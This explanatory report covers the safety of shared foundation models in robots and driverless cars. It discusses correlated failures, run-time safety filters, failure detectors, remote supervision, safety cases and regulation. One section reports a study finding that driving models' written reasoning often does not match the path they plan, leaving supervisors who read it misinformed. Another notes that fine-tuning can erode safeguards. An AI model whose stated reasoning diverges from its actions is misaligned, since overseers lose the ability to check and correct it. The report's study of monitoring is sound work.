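Evidence about ordinary mistakes comes mostly from outside robotics. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) used algorithmic fairness benchmarks to test whether systems with shared components fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably made failures more alike. The effects of sharing a foundation model were mixed and depended heavily on how developers adapted it. A company that fine-tunes a base model extensively on its own data might therefore remove many of the faults its product would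 otherwise share with others.

The result on training data matters for robots because many developers use the same public recordings, such as Open X-Embodiment. Two companies that use different base models could still have the same gaps in their data. If nearly all the recordings show opaque cups, both companies' robots may have trouble with clear ones.

Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards that the base model had. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned language models on harmless data and found that the models then complied with harmful requests more often. They didn't test robots, but their result suggests that a base model's score on a test like ASIMOV may not apply to a product fine-tuned from that model.

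A new version of a base model can fail less often overall but still break tasks that used to work. Suppose the old version fails 200 of 10,000 test scenes and the new one fails 100. The new version may have fixed 150 scenes and broken 50 others. If one of those 50 involves handing scissors to a child, the update has made every robot that performs that task more dangerous. Developers call such a new failure a regression, and they can detect it only by comparing the versions scene by scene. A company that uses the model in an unusual way may be the only one with the scenes needed to find it.

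Sharing a model can cause harm even if the model has no defect. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show mathematically that a group can make worse decisions overall when its members all use the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate for any one member using it alone. Their main example is hiring. If two employers use the same ranking and it misses a good applicant, both overlook her, whereas with separate rankings one of them might still notice her. Self-driving fleets could have a comparable problem if every car chose the same side street to avoid a jam.

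### The case for sharing a model

Sharing a model also has safety benefits, starting with testing. If ten developers each drive a separate model for a million miles without a certain kind of crash, each can conclude with 95% confidence that its model has fewer than about one such crash per 333,000 miles. If they all test the same model, their combined 10 million miles lower that limit to about one per 3.3 million. Their combined budget can also pay for tests of rarer scenes and for more specialists to look for faults. Pooling tests works only if the tests are varied and the ten products behave alike, and fine-tuning may make them behave differently.

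A developer can also correct every machine at once. On 20 April 2026, a single empty Waymo detected water on a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, but slowed down and drove on instead of stopping. Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that it responded the same day by restricting where and when all 3,791 vehicles could drive near flood-prone roads. The error was in how the system responded to the water it had detected, and Waymo doesn't state whether a learned model chose that response.

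Human drivers cannot be corrected in a comparable way. Fining the five people who passed the school bus in Austin would not teach anyone in Phoenix to stop for one.

How well this works in practice depends on the fault:

| Fault | First known incident | Early response | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | Software fix on 5–17 November | Violations continued |
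| Freeway construction | 11 April 2026 | Limits on freeway driving | More cars entered closures in May and November |
| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | Operating limits the same day | Final fix still in development on 6 May |

Waymo could restrict its fleet within hours or days, but finding a lasting repair took much longer, and two of the three repairs didn't end the problem. The Straits Times reports that Waymo repaired the fault involving police hand signals more quickly, finishing the update 13 days before it filed the recall.

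Unlike most developers of base models, Waymo owns all its cars and controls their software, so it can repair a fault across its whole fleet. If Nvidia found a dangerous fault in GR00T, it could publish a corrected version, but this would not change the copies that other companies had already downloaded and fine-tuned. Each company would have to adapt the new version, test it and send it to its customers, and some would probably never do so. A fault can therefore spread as widely between companies as within a fleet, but be harder to repair.

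### What would decide between the two effects?

Sharing a model reduces failures overall only if better testing and faster learning prevent more failures than sharing adds. Suppose ten companies each run 1,000 robots on their own separate model, and each year one dangerous fault gets past each company's tests and causes 20 failures before the company stops it. Together, the companies have 200 failures a year.

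Now suppose all 10,000 robots share one model, and better testing lets only two faults through. Each fault now causes failures ten times as fast. If engineers need the same number of days to stop it, each fault causes 200 failures, for a total of 400, twice as many as before. But if the developer can stop each fault after 20 failures, the total is only 40. Sharing a model is therefore safer when the developer can act on early reports, as Waymo did after the first flooded road.

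Early reports don't help if all the machines fail together. Ten such faults in separate models would each stop 1,000 robots, while a single fault in a shared model would stop all 10,000, so better testing would have to eliminate nine out of ten faults just to keep the expected number of failures the same. Releasing updates to part of the fleet first can limit this risk if the update itself triggers the failure, but it doesn't help if the trigger is a power cut or a rare scene. Waymo's August 2025 release didn't reach most of its fleet until mid-September, and the first known school-bus incident came about a week later.

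Researchers could measure how much a shared base model makes products fail alike by testing two products on the same difficult scenes and calculating

R = P(A and B both fail) / [P(A fails) × P(B fails)]

If the failures are independent, R is 1. Suppose two products each fail 100 of 2,000 scenes. By chance, they would both fail about 5 of the same scenes, so 60 shared failures would give an R of 12. Some scenes are hard for every model, so some of this overlap would exist even if the products used different base models. The researchers would therefore need to compare pairs of products that share a base model with pairs that don't, keeping the training recordings and average failure rates as similar as possible. If R were 12 for pairs that share a base model and 10 for pairs that don't, switching to a different base model would do little to make failures more independent. If the values were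 12 and 2, a second base model would be worth paying for, even if it were slightly less accurate.

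## How can such a model be bounded and monitored?

Engineers can't check every output that a network with billions of parameters might produce, but they can put simpler software between the model and the motors to block certain movements, and use other software or people to notice when the model is going wrong. Blocking works well for hazards that can be measured as distance, speed or force. For other hazards, a person or another program has to judge what the model is doing.

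### A simple channel that overrules the model

Run-time assurance pairs a controller too complex to verify fully with a simple one that engineers can verify. A monitor tracks how close the machine is to a limit, such as a minimum distance from people, and the simple controller takes over before the machine crosses it. Lui Sha, a computer scientist who helped develop the idea, gave the Boeing 777 as an example in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). The plane's main flight software was new and sophisticated, while the backup used control laws from the older 747.

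The takeover has to start early enough to keep the machine within its limit. If an arm moving at 1 metre a second needs 10 cm to stop, and the monitor checks its position every 20 milliseconds, the arm can travel 2 cm between checks. The monitor therefore has to act at least 12 cm from the limit, plus a margin for sensor error.

The simple controller also needs a safe action to take. An arm bolted to a bench can usually just stop, but a humanoid that cuts power to its legs falls over, and a car that stops in a freeway lane may be hit from behind.

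A control barrier function makes the intervention gradual. Engineers define a function h(x), where x is the state of the machine and its surroundings, so that h is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the limit. Every command must then satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

where dh/dt is how fast h changes under that command and α is a positive constant. In words, the closer the machine is to the limit, the more slowly it may approach, and at the limit it may not go any closer. Even if the machine always approaches as fast as the rule allows, h shrinks as e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

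The software sends the motors the permitted command that is closest to what the policy wanted:

minimise ‖a − π(o, ℓ)‖² over all a that satisfy dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

Suppose a gripper must stay 10 cm from a person's hand and α is 2 per second. With the gripper 30 cm away, h is 0.2 metres, so the gap may close at up to 0.4 metres a second. At 15 cm, the limit is 0.1 metres a second. If the policy's command would close the gap more slowly than the limit, the filter doesn't change it. But if the hand moves toward the gripper at 0.5 metres a second when they are 30 cm apart, the gripper has to back away at 0.1 metres a second or faster. If the arm can't retreat that fast, no command satisfies the condition and the guarantee fails.

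### How far behind should a car stay?

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) applies similar reasoning to traffic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed it in 2017. For one car following another, RSS assumes that the car in front brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind keeps accelerating until it responds and then brakes less hard. The minimum distance is

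d = v_r ρ + ½ a_max ρ² + (v_r + a_max ρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a_max is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b_min is the braking it then guarantees, and b_max is the hardest braking expected from the car in front. (If the result is negative, the distance is zero.)

Suppose one car is following another, both at 20 metres a second (72 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² for 0.5 seconds before it responds, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it responds, reaching 21 metres a second, and needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The safe distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres, which is a two-second gap. If the gap gets any smaller, the rear car must respond within half a second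 by braking at 4 m/s² or more.

The safe following distance depends heavily on the assumptions. Raising the response time to one second increases it to 56.5 metres. With the original response time, 12.8 metres is enough if the rear car, like the front car, can be relied on to brake at 8 m/s². Cautious assumptions leave gaps that other drivers will cut into, but less cautious ones may be wrong on a wet road.

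### What the equations take for granted

Both methods assume that the software has accurate positions and speeds for the objects around it. If the car in front is doing 15 metres a second but the sensors report 20, the safe distance is 51 metres, but the rear car's software will treat 40 metres as safe. An undetected pedestrian doesn't appear in the calculation. If the monitor gets its list of objects from the same network as the planner, neither will account for a cyclist that the network misses, which is a common-cause failure.

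A separate laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest solid object reduces this risk. But it can't distinguish a child from an empty box, so the machine has to stop for both.

Hu and colleagues see a similar advantage in driving systems that use a VLM for guidance and a separate planner for the path, because the planner can enforce physical limits regardless of the VLM's output. The planner still can't check whether the guidance makes sense.

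Semantic harm is harder to express as a barrier. For a hot pan, h(x) could be the distance from the pan to the nearest soft toy, but the system would then have to recognise the toy and identify the pan as hot and the toy as flammable. The barrier would guarantee only that the pan stays away from objects the model has labelled as flammable.

These hazards can't be left to a check after the movement either. Li and colleagues point out that a content filter can remove harmful text after a model has written it, but can't undo a physical action.

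### Two industrial approaches

Google DeepMind builds some of the protection into the model. Google reports gains in safe task completion of 33% near obstacles and 43% near people, which NDTV's *Google Teaches Household Robots To Keep Children And Pets Safe* attributes to guidance that steers Gemini Robotics 2.5 around hazards as it works.

Success can't exceed 100%, so without the guidance the robot finished safely near people in at most 70% of trials if the gain is relative, and at most 57% if it is in percentage points. Either way, the robot failed at the task or did something unsafe in at least three trials out of ten.

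The guidance is useful if it produces sensible detours instead of constant emergency stops. It is not run-time assurance in the sense above, because Google hasn't presented it as a simple, verified channel. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that the model runs on cloud servers, so the robot needs another way to stop for a toddler who runs in front of it.

Nvidia sells hardware and software for such a separate channel. Its *Inside NVIDIA Halos for Robotics* describes the IGX Thor computer module, which has a "safety island", a small processor with its own power, clock and connections. The island should keep running if a fault crashes the main AI processor. In one version of the software, the AI runs in one virtual machine and the safety functions in another, under QNX, an operating system with a long history in certified equipment.

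Halos can also use cameras mounted around a worksite. A ceiling camera can detect a person behind a shelf before the robot's own cameras can, and it is less likely to be blinded by the same glare. But software still has to recognise the person in the picture. Agility, which makes the humanoid Digit, is building Halos into its system for detecting people.

The company's evidence consists largely of certificates and measures of effort, such as 18,000 engineering years spent on vehicle safety. The company gives no accident or detection rates for robots that use Halos. The module is "capable" of SIL 3, the second-highest level in an international standard for safety equipment, but this describes only the component, and a robot built around it could still have badly chosen limits or a camera pointing the wrong way.

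### Detecting that a policy is about to fail

A robot can stay within every limit and still be about to drop a cup, so researchers have built detectors that look for signs of failure in the policy itself.

Gu, Ju and colleagues (*SAFE*, 2025) found that a VLA's internal activations tend to move into the same region when it is failing, even on different tasks. They trained a small network to turn those activations into a failure score. On simulated tasks that the network hadn't trained on, a failed run got a higher score than a successful one about 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Computing the score takes less than a millisecond.

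The score needs a threshold, which Gu and colleagues set by conformal prediction. This method uses the scores from a set of successful runs to choose a level that only a fraction α of new successful runs should exceed. With α = 0.1, one successful run in ten would raise a false alarm. This rate holds only if the new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and runs in an unfamiliar kitchen won't.

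A failure detector can score well and still warn too late to be useful. In two of SAFE's real-robot examples, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained a similar detector, VLA-TuG, only on what happens before a failure. They then measured the share of failures it caught by the moment of failure, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. On this measure, alarms unrelated to failure would score roughly 20% or less.

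| Test | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, new tasks | SAFE, familiar tasks | SAFE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, with π0.5 | 75.1% | 47.9% | 75.5% | 34.9% |
| LIBERO-X, with a whole skill held out | 67.8% | 39.0% | 62.5% | 30.1% |
| Real robot | 47.6% | 25.8% | 44.5% | 25.1% |

VLA-TuG clearly improves on SAFE for new tasks in these simulations, but neither is much better than chance on new tasks with a real robot. Google's Gemini model labelled the failure times in the videos, so some of the reference answers may be wrong.

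Podolinsky and colleagues also set limits on false alarms and missed failures together. Their method gives no threshold if the calibration data can't support both limits, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated runs, depending on the target. When it gave one, both limits held every time on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in only 40% to 86% of runs. Giving no threshold is much better than guaranteeing a rate the detector can't achieve, but it leaves some robots without a monitor.

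False alarms matter more as the robot gets better. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is real is

P(failure | alarm) = fD / [fD + (1 − f)F]

where f is the share of attempts that fail, D is the share of failures detected and F is the false-alarm rate. Suppose a robot makes 10,000 attempts a day and fails in 4% of them, and its detector catches 70% of failures with 15% false alarms. It would correctly flag 280 failures a day and interrupt 1,440 attempts that would have succeeded, so only 16% of alarms would be real. With the same detector on a robot that fails half the time, 82% would be.

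### Unfamiliar scenes and changes of plan

Collecting failures for training is expensive and can be dangerous. *VLA-FAIL*, by Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), avoids this by looking for two other warning signs. One is an unfamiliar situation, which the method measures with the Mahalanobis distance:

s = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is a list of activations from the policy's last layer, μ is their average over the training data, and Σ describes how much they normally vary, separately and together. If f contained only one activation, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, a value of 8 would give s = (8 − 5)² = 9.

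The other sign is a policy that keeps changing its plan. VLA-FAIL compares the unused part of each action chunk with the start of the next one. If the two repeatedly differ, the robot is probably in trouble. This check may work less well with real-time chunking, which is designed to make each new chunk fit the last.

Seligmann and colleagues tested VLA-FAIL on six real tasks, with about 80 runs for each policy. It added only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each calculation. The two signs worked best on different tasks, and combining them gave the most consistent results. The average detection time, adjusted for false alarms, ranged from 8% to 49% of the way through a run, with missed failures counted as 100%. Because this measures detection time against the length of the run, it doesn't show whether the alarm came before the failure. If a cup falls ten seconds into a one-minute run, an alarm at 20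 seconds looks early but comes too late to prevent the fall.

*FailureSpot* has a related problem. Ma and colleagues (2026) report that its most accurate setting raised alarms before the average time of failure, but in some runs the alarm could still have come after the failure.

VLA-TuG counts an alarm as early even if it comes at the moment of failure. In one of its simulated tests, the score updates only every 0.4 seconds, so an "early" alarm may not leave time for even one new set of movements. Such an alarm may be enough for a robot that can pause and try again. Podolinsky and colleagues show a robot pausing before it misses a mushroom and then grasping it after a correction, but this was a demonstration, and they did not measure how often such corrections work.

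All these detectors look for signs that the policy is having difficulty with its task. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that theirs can miss a policy that confidently ignores its instruction. A robot that smoothly places a hot pan on a toy may also go undetected, because the policy is performing the task without difficulty.

### Does a driving model do what it writes?

Written reasoning might reveal such mistakes. Google DeepMind says reasoning in words makes its robot models' decisions more transparent. Nvidia's Alpamayo driving models write a "chain of causation" before each path, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side." A passenger or engineer could read this and object, if the sentence describes what the car is about to do.

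Alpamayo's design doesn't guarantee that its driving follows the reasoning it writes. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action expert receives the reasoning sentence along with the VLM's stored processing of the images, the car's past motion and the prompt. The expert can therefore produce a good path without using the sentence. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) claims that reinforcement learning keeps the reasoning consistent with the driving.

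Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested how much the reasoning written by four driving models affects the path each model plans. They kept the images the same, changed the meaning of the model's own sentence, and measured how far the path moved. They then subtracted the movement caused by a rewording that kept the meaning, and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

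Alpamayo 1.5 responded most consistently to changes in the meaning of its text. Rewriting its decision moved its path by 0.64 metres on average, or 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler affected two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, more than changing its meaning did, so the presence of text seems to influence them more than its content.

In a simpler test, Manalu and colleagues checked whether the path ended on the side that the model had named:

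| Model | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|
| AutoVLA, on the DriveLM data | 187 of 202 scenes (93%) |
| AutoVLA, on Nvidia's data | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 (46%) |

The Alpamayo results are no better than chance, but the test may exaggerate the problem. A car that nudges left within a lane that bends right can end up to the right of where it started. Alpamayo often writes about small nudges, so the test could miss many of them on curved roads. Comparing the path with the centre of the lane would be fairer. The version of Alpamayo-R1 in this study also lacked the reinforcement learning that Nvidia credits with keeping the model's words and driving consistent, but Alpamayo 1.5 had reinforcement learning and still scored 46%.

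The team also edited objects out of the camera images. The models' sentences no longer mentioned the removed objects, so the sentences depended on what was in the images. But the path didn't always change to match the new sentence. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's sentence changed from "nudge right" to "nudge left", while its path stayed almost the same.

A weak link between the sentences a model writes and the path it plans isn't always bad for safety. If someone inserts "the path ahead is clear" while a pedestrian is crossing, the car should ignore it. But a weak link is bad for oversight, because a supervisor who approves the sentence hasn't approved the path. Engineers can still use the sentences to search for odd cases afterwards, but the path itself is better evidence of whether a movement is safe.

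### How well do people supervise?

Tesla's driver assistance relies on the driver to catch its mistakes. People are poor at watching a system that rarely fails, and they get less practice at taking over as it improves. In 2024, NHTSA published a review of crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's older system. Of 109 crashes with enough data to judge, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 59, and for at least ten seconds in 19. An attentive driver would normally have braked or steered in that time. The review covered only crashes, so it doesn't show how often drivers stepped in successfully.

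Drivers also need time to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers in a simulator at motorway speed. When the car prompted them to take control, with no emergency, they took a median of about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 if they had been reading. The slowest needed more than 20 seconds. At 30 metres a second, a car travels 138 metres in 4.6 seconds. Drivers react faster when they can see danger, but the test also gave them a clear prompt, which they won't get from a model that doesn't detect its own mistake.

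Driverless taxis use remote assistance. When the software has low confidence in what to do, the car can stop and request help from a person, so a few seconds' delay is usually harmless. Steering a moving car remotely is much harder because the operator acts on delayed video. Remote staff also make mistakes, as when a Waymo assistant wrongly answered that a school bus had no active signals.

Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, said in 2023 that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars and that its cars were receiving help 2% to 4% of the time. At 3%, an assistant with 20 cars would be busy about 60% of the time, and when one car asked for help, there would be a 44% chance that at least one of the other 19 already needed it. Sharing assistants across the fleet largely solves this. With 50 assistants for 1,000 cars, all 50 would be busy less than 1% of the time.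 This assumes that cars need help independently of one another, which they did not during San Francisco's power cut.

Robots in factories and warehouses could share supervisors in the same way. In *Fleet-DAgger* (2022), Hoque and colleagues simulated 100 robots with ten supervisors, using software to decide which robots needed help most. They also tried the approach with four real arms and two people. They chose these ratios for the experiments, which don't show how many robots one person can safely watch.

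That number depends largely on the failure detector. Suppose each robot makes one attempt a minute, and a person needs 30 seconds to handle each alarm. The detector from the earlier example catches 70% of failures and has a 15% false alarm rate. It would raise an alarm on 17% of attempts, so 11 robots would keep one person almost continuously busy. If the false alarm rate fell to 5%, one person could handle 26 robots. In both cases, the person would have almost no time to look for failures the detector missed.

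## Who has to show that such a system is safe?

Speed limits, failure detectors and remote staff reduce risk, but somebody still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In Europe, a public authority decides before a driverless car goes on sale, while in the United States the maker decides and the government can object later. With shared models, the company that sells a robot may have to vouch for a network that another company trained.

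### A safety case for a delivery robot

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose a company sells a small wheeled robot that carries groceries. It claims that the robot poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians on the pavements of one town, in daylight, at up to 6 km/h. These conditions are the robot's operational design domain. The company then splits the claim into smaller ones that it can test:

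- The robot detects anyone in its path from at least 2 metres away. The evidence is 3,000 test encounters without a miss.
- It stops within 1.5 metres of the point where its camera captures the person. The evidence is a set of braking tests in which it needed 1.2 metres.
- A spring closes the brakes if the computer fails. The evidence is a test in which engineers cut the power.

By the 3/n rule, 3,000 encounters without a miss put the upper limit on the miss rate at 1 in 1,000. That would be far too high if every miss injured someone, so the company also has to argue that most people step aside and that a light robot at walking pace rarely hurts anyone. If a later model weighs three times as much, the argument about injuries fails, however good the cameras are.

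Suppose the developer of the base model replaces version A with version B, which makes fewer mistakes on average. The 3,000 encounters tested version A, so they no longer provide direct evidence for the detection claim. The update can also affect the braking claim, even though that claim doesn't mention the model and the brakes haven't changed. If version B takes 0.3 seconds longer to process an image, the robot travels another 50 cm before it brakes, its stopping distance rises from 1.2 to 1.7 metres, and the company has to retest the braking claim too.

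The company could replay the stored images from all 3,000 encounters through version B in an afternoon. This open-loop test would show whether version B detects the same people, but not how the robot would behave around them. If the company then ran 300 live encounters without a miss, those alone would only put the limit at 1 in 100. Somebody outside the company should check its judgement of how far the replayed images make up for the missing live tests. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, warns that safety cases could otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations".

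### Standards written for ordinary software

ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic safety in cars, is adapted from IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety equipment in general. Under both, engineers list the hazards, write requirements to control them, and break those requirements down until a programmer can implement each one and a tester can check it. This works well for a requirement such as "never release the parking brake above 5 km/h".

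The requirement "detect pedestrians" can't be broken down this way. Nobody can write out everything a pedestrian might look like, so developers train a network instead. Common measures of testing are also uninformative for a network. Engineers often measure what share of a program's lines their tests have run, but a network performs much the same operations on every image. Testing it on one photograph can run nearly all of the code and still show almost nothing about how it will handle the next.

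ISO 26262 also focuses on malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. When a network misses a pedestrian in low sun, there may be no malfunction, because the computer works and the code does what its programmers wrote.

Measuring the failure rate directly isn't a practical substitute. At SIL 3, the level that Nvidia quotes for its robot safety module, a function in continuous use must average less than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. Showing that from operation alone would take about 30 million hours without such a failure, or nearly three and a half years for 1,000 robots running day and night. The test could have to start again with each new version of the model.

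Several newer standards try to fill these gaps:

| Standard | Status | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Published in 2022 | Hazards in cars that arise with no malfunction, such as glare hiding a pedestrian |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024 as a specification, a step below a full standard | Safety of AI in road vehicles, including its training data |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | A long list of what the safety case for an autonomous product should address |
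| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Revised in 2025 | Updated safety requirements for industrial robots and their installation |
| ISO 25785-1 | Draft | Robots that must keep balancing to stay upright, for which cutting the power is not a safe stop |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In development | How to use AI in functions that safety depends on, in any industry |

NVIDIA still called ISO/IEC TS 22440 "emerging" in June 2026. The company leads the work on that specification and contributes to ISO 25785-1, so it has influence over standards for products it sells.

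None of these documents sets a limit on how often a network may miss a pedestrian. They describe what a company should look for and justify, but leave the acceptable rate to the company, its customers and regulators. Companies don't have to follow them unless a law or contract requires it, although a court may ask why they didn't.

### What the law requires before and after sale

| Rules | Before sale | After sale | Software updates |
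|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185, driverless vehicles | The maker must convince an approval authority | The maker monitors its vehicles and reports problems | The authority must extend its approval if an update affects what it approved |
| EU Machinery Regulation, most robots | The maker assesses the risks and usually declares compliance itself | The maker must correct or recall unsafe machines | An unplanned change that adds risk and requires new safeguards can make whoever changed the machine its legal manufacturer |
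| US federal vehicle rules | The maker certifies that the vehicle meets existing standards | The maker reports crashes and recalls defective vehicles | No prior approval |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | A company must satisfy the government that the car drives safely and legally | The same company answers for how the car drives | The company must keep meeting the conditions of its authorisation |
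| China, automated driving | The maker needs government approval | The maker must report and recall defects | New or changed automated driving functions need approval |

The UN's vehicle forum adopted two versions of its rules in June 2026. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. A parallel Global Technical Regulation lets countries, including those where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, write the same requirements into their own laws.

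In its formal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object to Regulation 185, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules would take effect in about a month, which was too early for this regulation.

Under the rules, a manufacturer needs an audited safety management system, test results from simulation, tracks and roads, and a safety case for its stated operating conditions. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on these requirements and on monitoring after sale than on strict pass-or-fail tests. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, likewise found no numerical performance requirements in the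 draft.

The car has to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lets makers choose how to establish that level, with no method presumed better. Consumer Reports objects that a hypothetical driver is not an adequate standard without objective criteria. The choice could matter a great deal because, for example, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is relative to average drivers, not careful ones.

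The UN rules do not cover assisted driving (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). Systems such as Tesla's FSD (Supervised) come under other rules, including UN Regulation 171 (published by EUR-Lex), under which the driver remains responsible.

### Does every new version need a new approval?

Under UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates, a vehicle maker has to check whether an update affects anything an authority has approved. With ordinary code, engineers can often show that a change to the parking software does not affect the emergency brake. Retraining a network can change millions of weights at once, and any of them might affect how the car responds to a cyclist.

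In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed auditing how a company manages its AI, including its data, training, testing and changes. One aim, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, is to avoid requiring a new approval for each model update. This would let companies repair faults quickly. But Waymo's school-bus fault came from a routine update, and an audit would have helped only if it had required the company to rerun school-bus scenes before release.

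Japan raised a related concern that month about end-to-end systems. Engineers may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause, which makes it harder to show that an update has fixed the problem. Japan asked the UN working group to consider whether such systems need separate requirements. The group's deadline for proposals is January 2029, and several generations of models will probably be on the road before then.

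### Europe's rules for cars and robots

The EU has had its own approval rules for driverless vehicles since 2022, but they cap registrations at 1,500 a year for each vehicle type. Waymo's 4,488 American cars would fill three years of that quota. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) opened the way to unlimited numbers only for automated valet parking, where cars move very slowly. It also requires a maker to extend its safety management, through contracts or other arrangements, to every organisation that helps develop its driving system, which would include the supplier of a base model.

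The delivery robot isn't a car, so in the EU its maker would mainly have to follow machinery law. The new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, requires an independent body to assess certain machines in which a safety function relies on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether this covers a network whose weights stay fixed after training. A maker can avoid the question by giving the safety function to a conventional laser scanner that stops the robot whatever the model does. This is often good engineering, but the scanner won't prevent harm that depends on the meaning of a task, such as delivering bleach to a child.

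The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws. The Act leaves cars largely to vehicle law.

### The United States, Britain and China

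American carmakers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, but no federal standard yet covers automated driving. The main checks come after sale, through NHTSA's investigations and recalls. NHTSA also requires crash reports, although it has asked to renew that requirement in what it calls a streamlined form. Consumer Reports wants the agency to collect mileage as well.

Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the UN text into its regulations. GlobalAutoRegs reports that NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, plans chapters on safety cases and remote assistance, and is taking comments until July 2027.

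States fill part of the gap. California requires a permit before driverless cars can carry the public, and a company must apply again before extending the service to new types of road or weather. Texas also requires authorisation, which a company gets largely by certifying that it meets the state's conditions. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, is meant to replace these differing state rules with a federal framework.

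American law places most of the duty for robot safety at work on employers, who must keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. No federal agency approves a general-purpose robot before it goes on sale.

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, one company, called the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how a car drives itself. A person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for the way the car drove itself. The government plans to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027. Under an older law from 2018, the car's insurer pays the victim first and can then pursue the maker. The insurer can also refuse to pay policyholders for their own injuries if they failed to install an update they knew was critical to safety.

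China has the strictest rule on updates. Since 2021, its industry ministry has barred makers from adding or changing automated driving functions through a software update without approval. In January, China's representative told the UN group that the country's regulation builds on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

### One fault, three companies

Suppose version B of the base model often mistakes a person sitting on the ground for a bag of rubbish. The maker of the delivery robot fine-tunes version B and tests it by replaying old recordings, which show almost nobody sitting down, so it misses the fault. A supermarket buys the robots. Its staff hear about two near misses but don't report them. Then a robot drives into a man sitting against a wall and breaks his ankle.

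Each company could have prevented the accident. The model's developer could have tested more postures, the robot maker could have staged new encounters, and the supermarket could have passed on the complaints. Each could also blame the others, and the developer could use its published documents to do so.

In effect, Google DeepMind leaves the robot maker to supply most of the safety case for its on-device VLA. According to the model card, the company evaluated the model mainly on standing two-armed robots, and the card does not cover the risks of mobile robots or whole-body control. The company tracked collision rates on particular robots but does not publish them in the card. It recommends that users add another model to judge what is dangerous, as well as hardware-specific safety mechanisms and low-level controllers for collisions, balance and force.

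The model card for the planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, prohibits safety-critical uses. For known limitations, Google DeepMind refers readers to the model card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the general model on which the planner is built. Developers of open models promise even less. Physical Intelligence released π0 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which provides software "as is" and disclaims liability as far as the law allows.

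These warnings are useful because a maker who reads them knows that nobody has shown the model to be safe in a vehicle. But they include no failure rate for the maker's safety case, so the maker has to measure one itself.

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, the terms between the companies wouldn't limit the injured man's claim. Software counts as a product, so he could sue the model's developer as well as the robot maker if the model was defective. A court could presume a defect if the technology made one excessively difficult to prove. The developer could escape liability by showing that the robot's design was at fault, for example because the maker mounted the camera too high to see people on the ground. In the United States, liability depends mostly on state law, and courts have not settled whether software counts as a product.

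Under Article 25 of the AI Act, if a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider normally has to supply documents and technical help, unless it clearly ruled out such a use. A disclaimer that looks like a safety warning could therefore leave a robot maker without the evidence it needs. Developers of general-purpose models have a separate duty to document their models for the companies that build on them, but the Commission's guidelines define those models mainly by their ability to generate text, speech, images or video. A VLA that outputs only movements may fall outside that definition.

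### The base model or the finished product?

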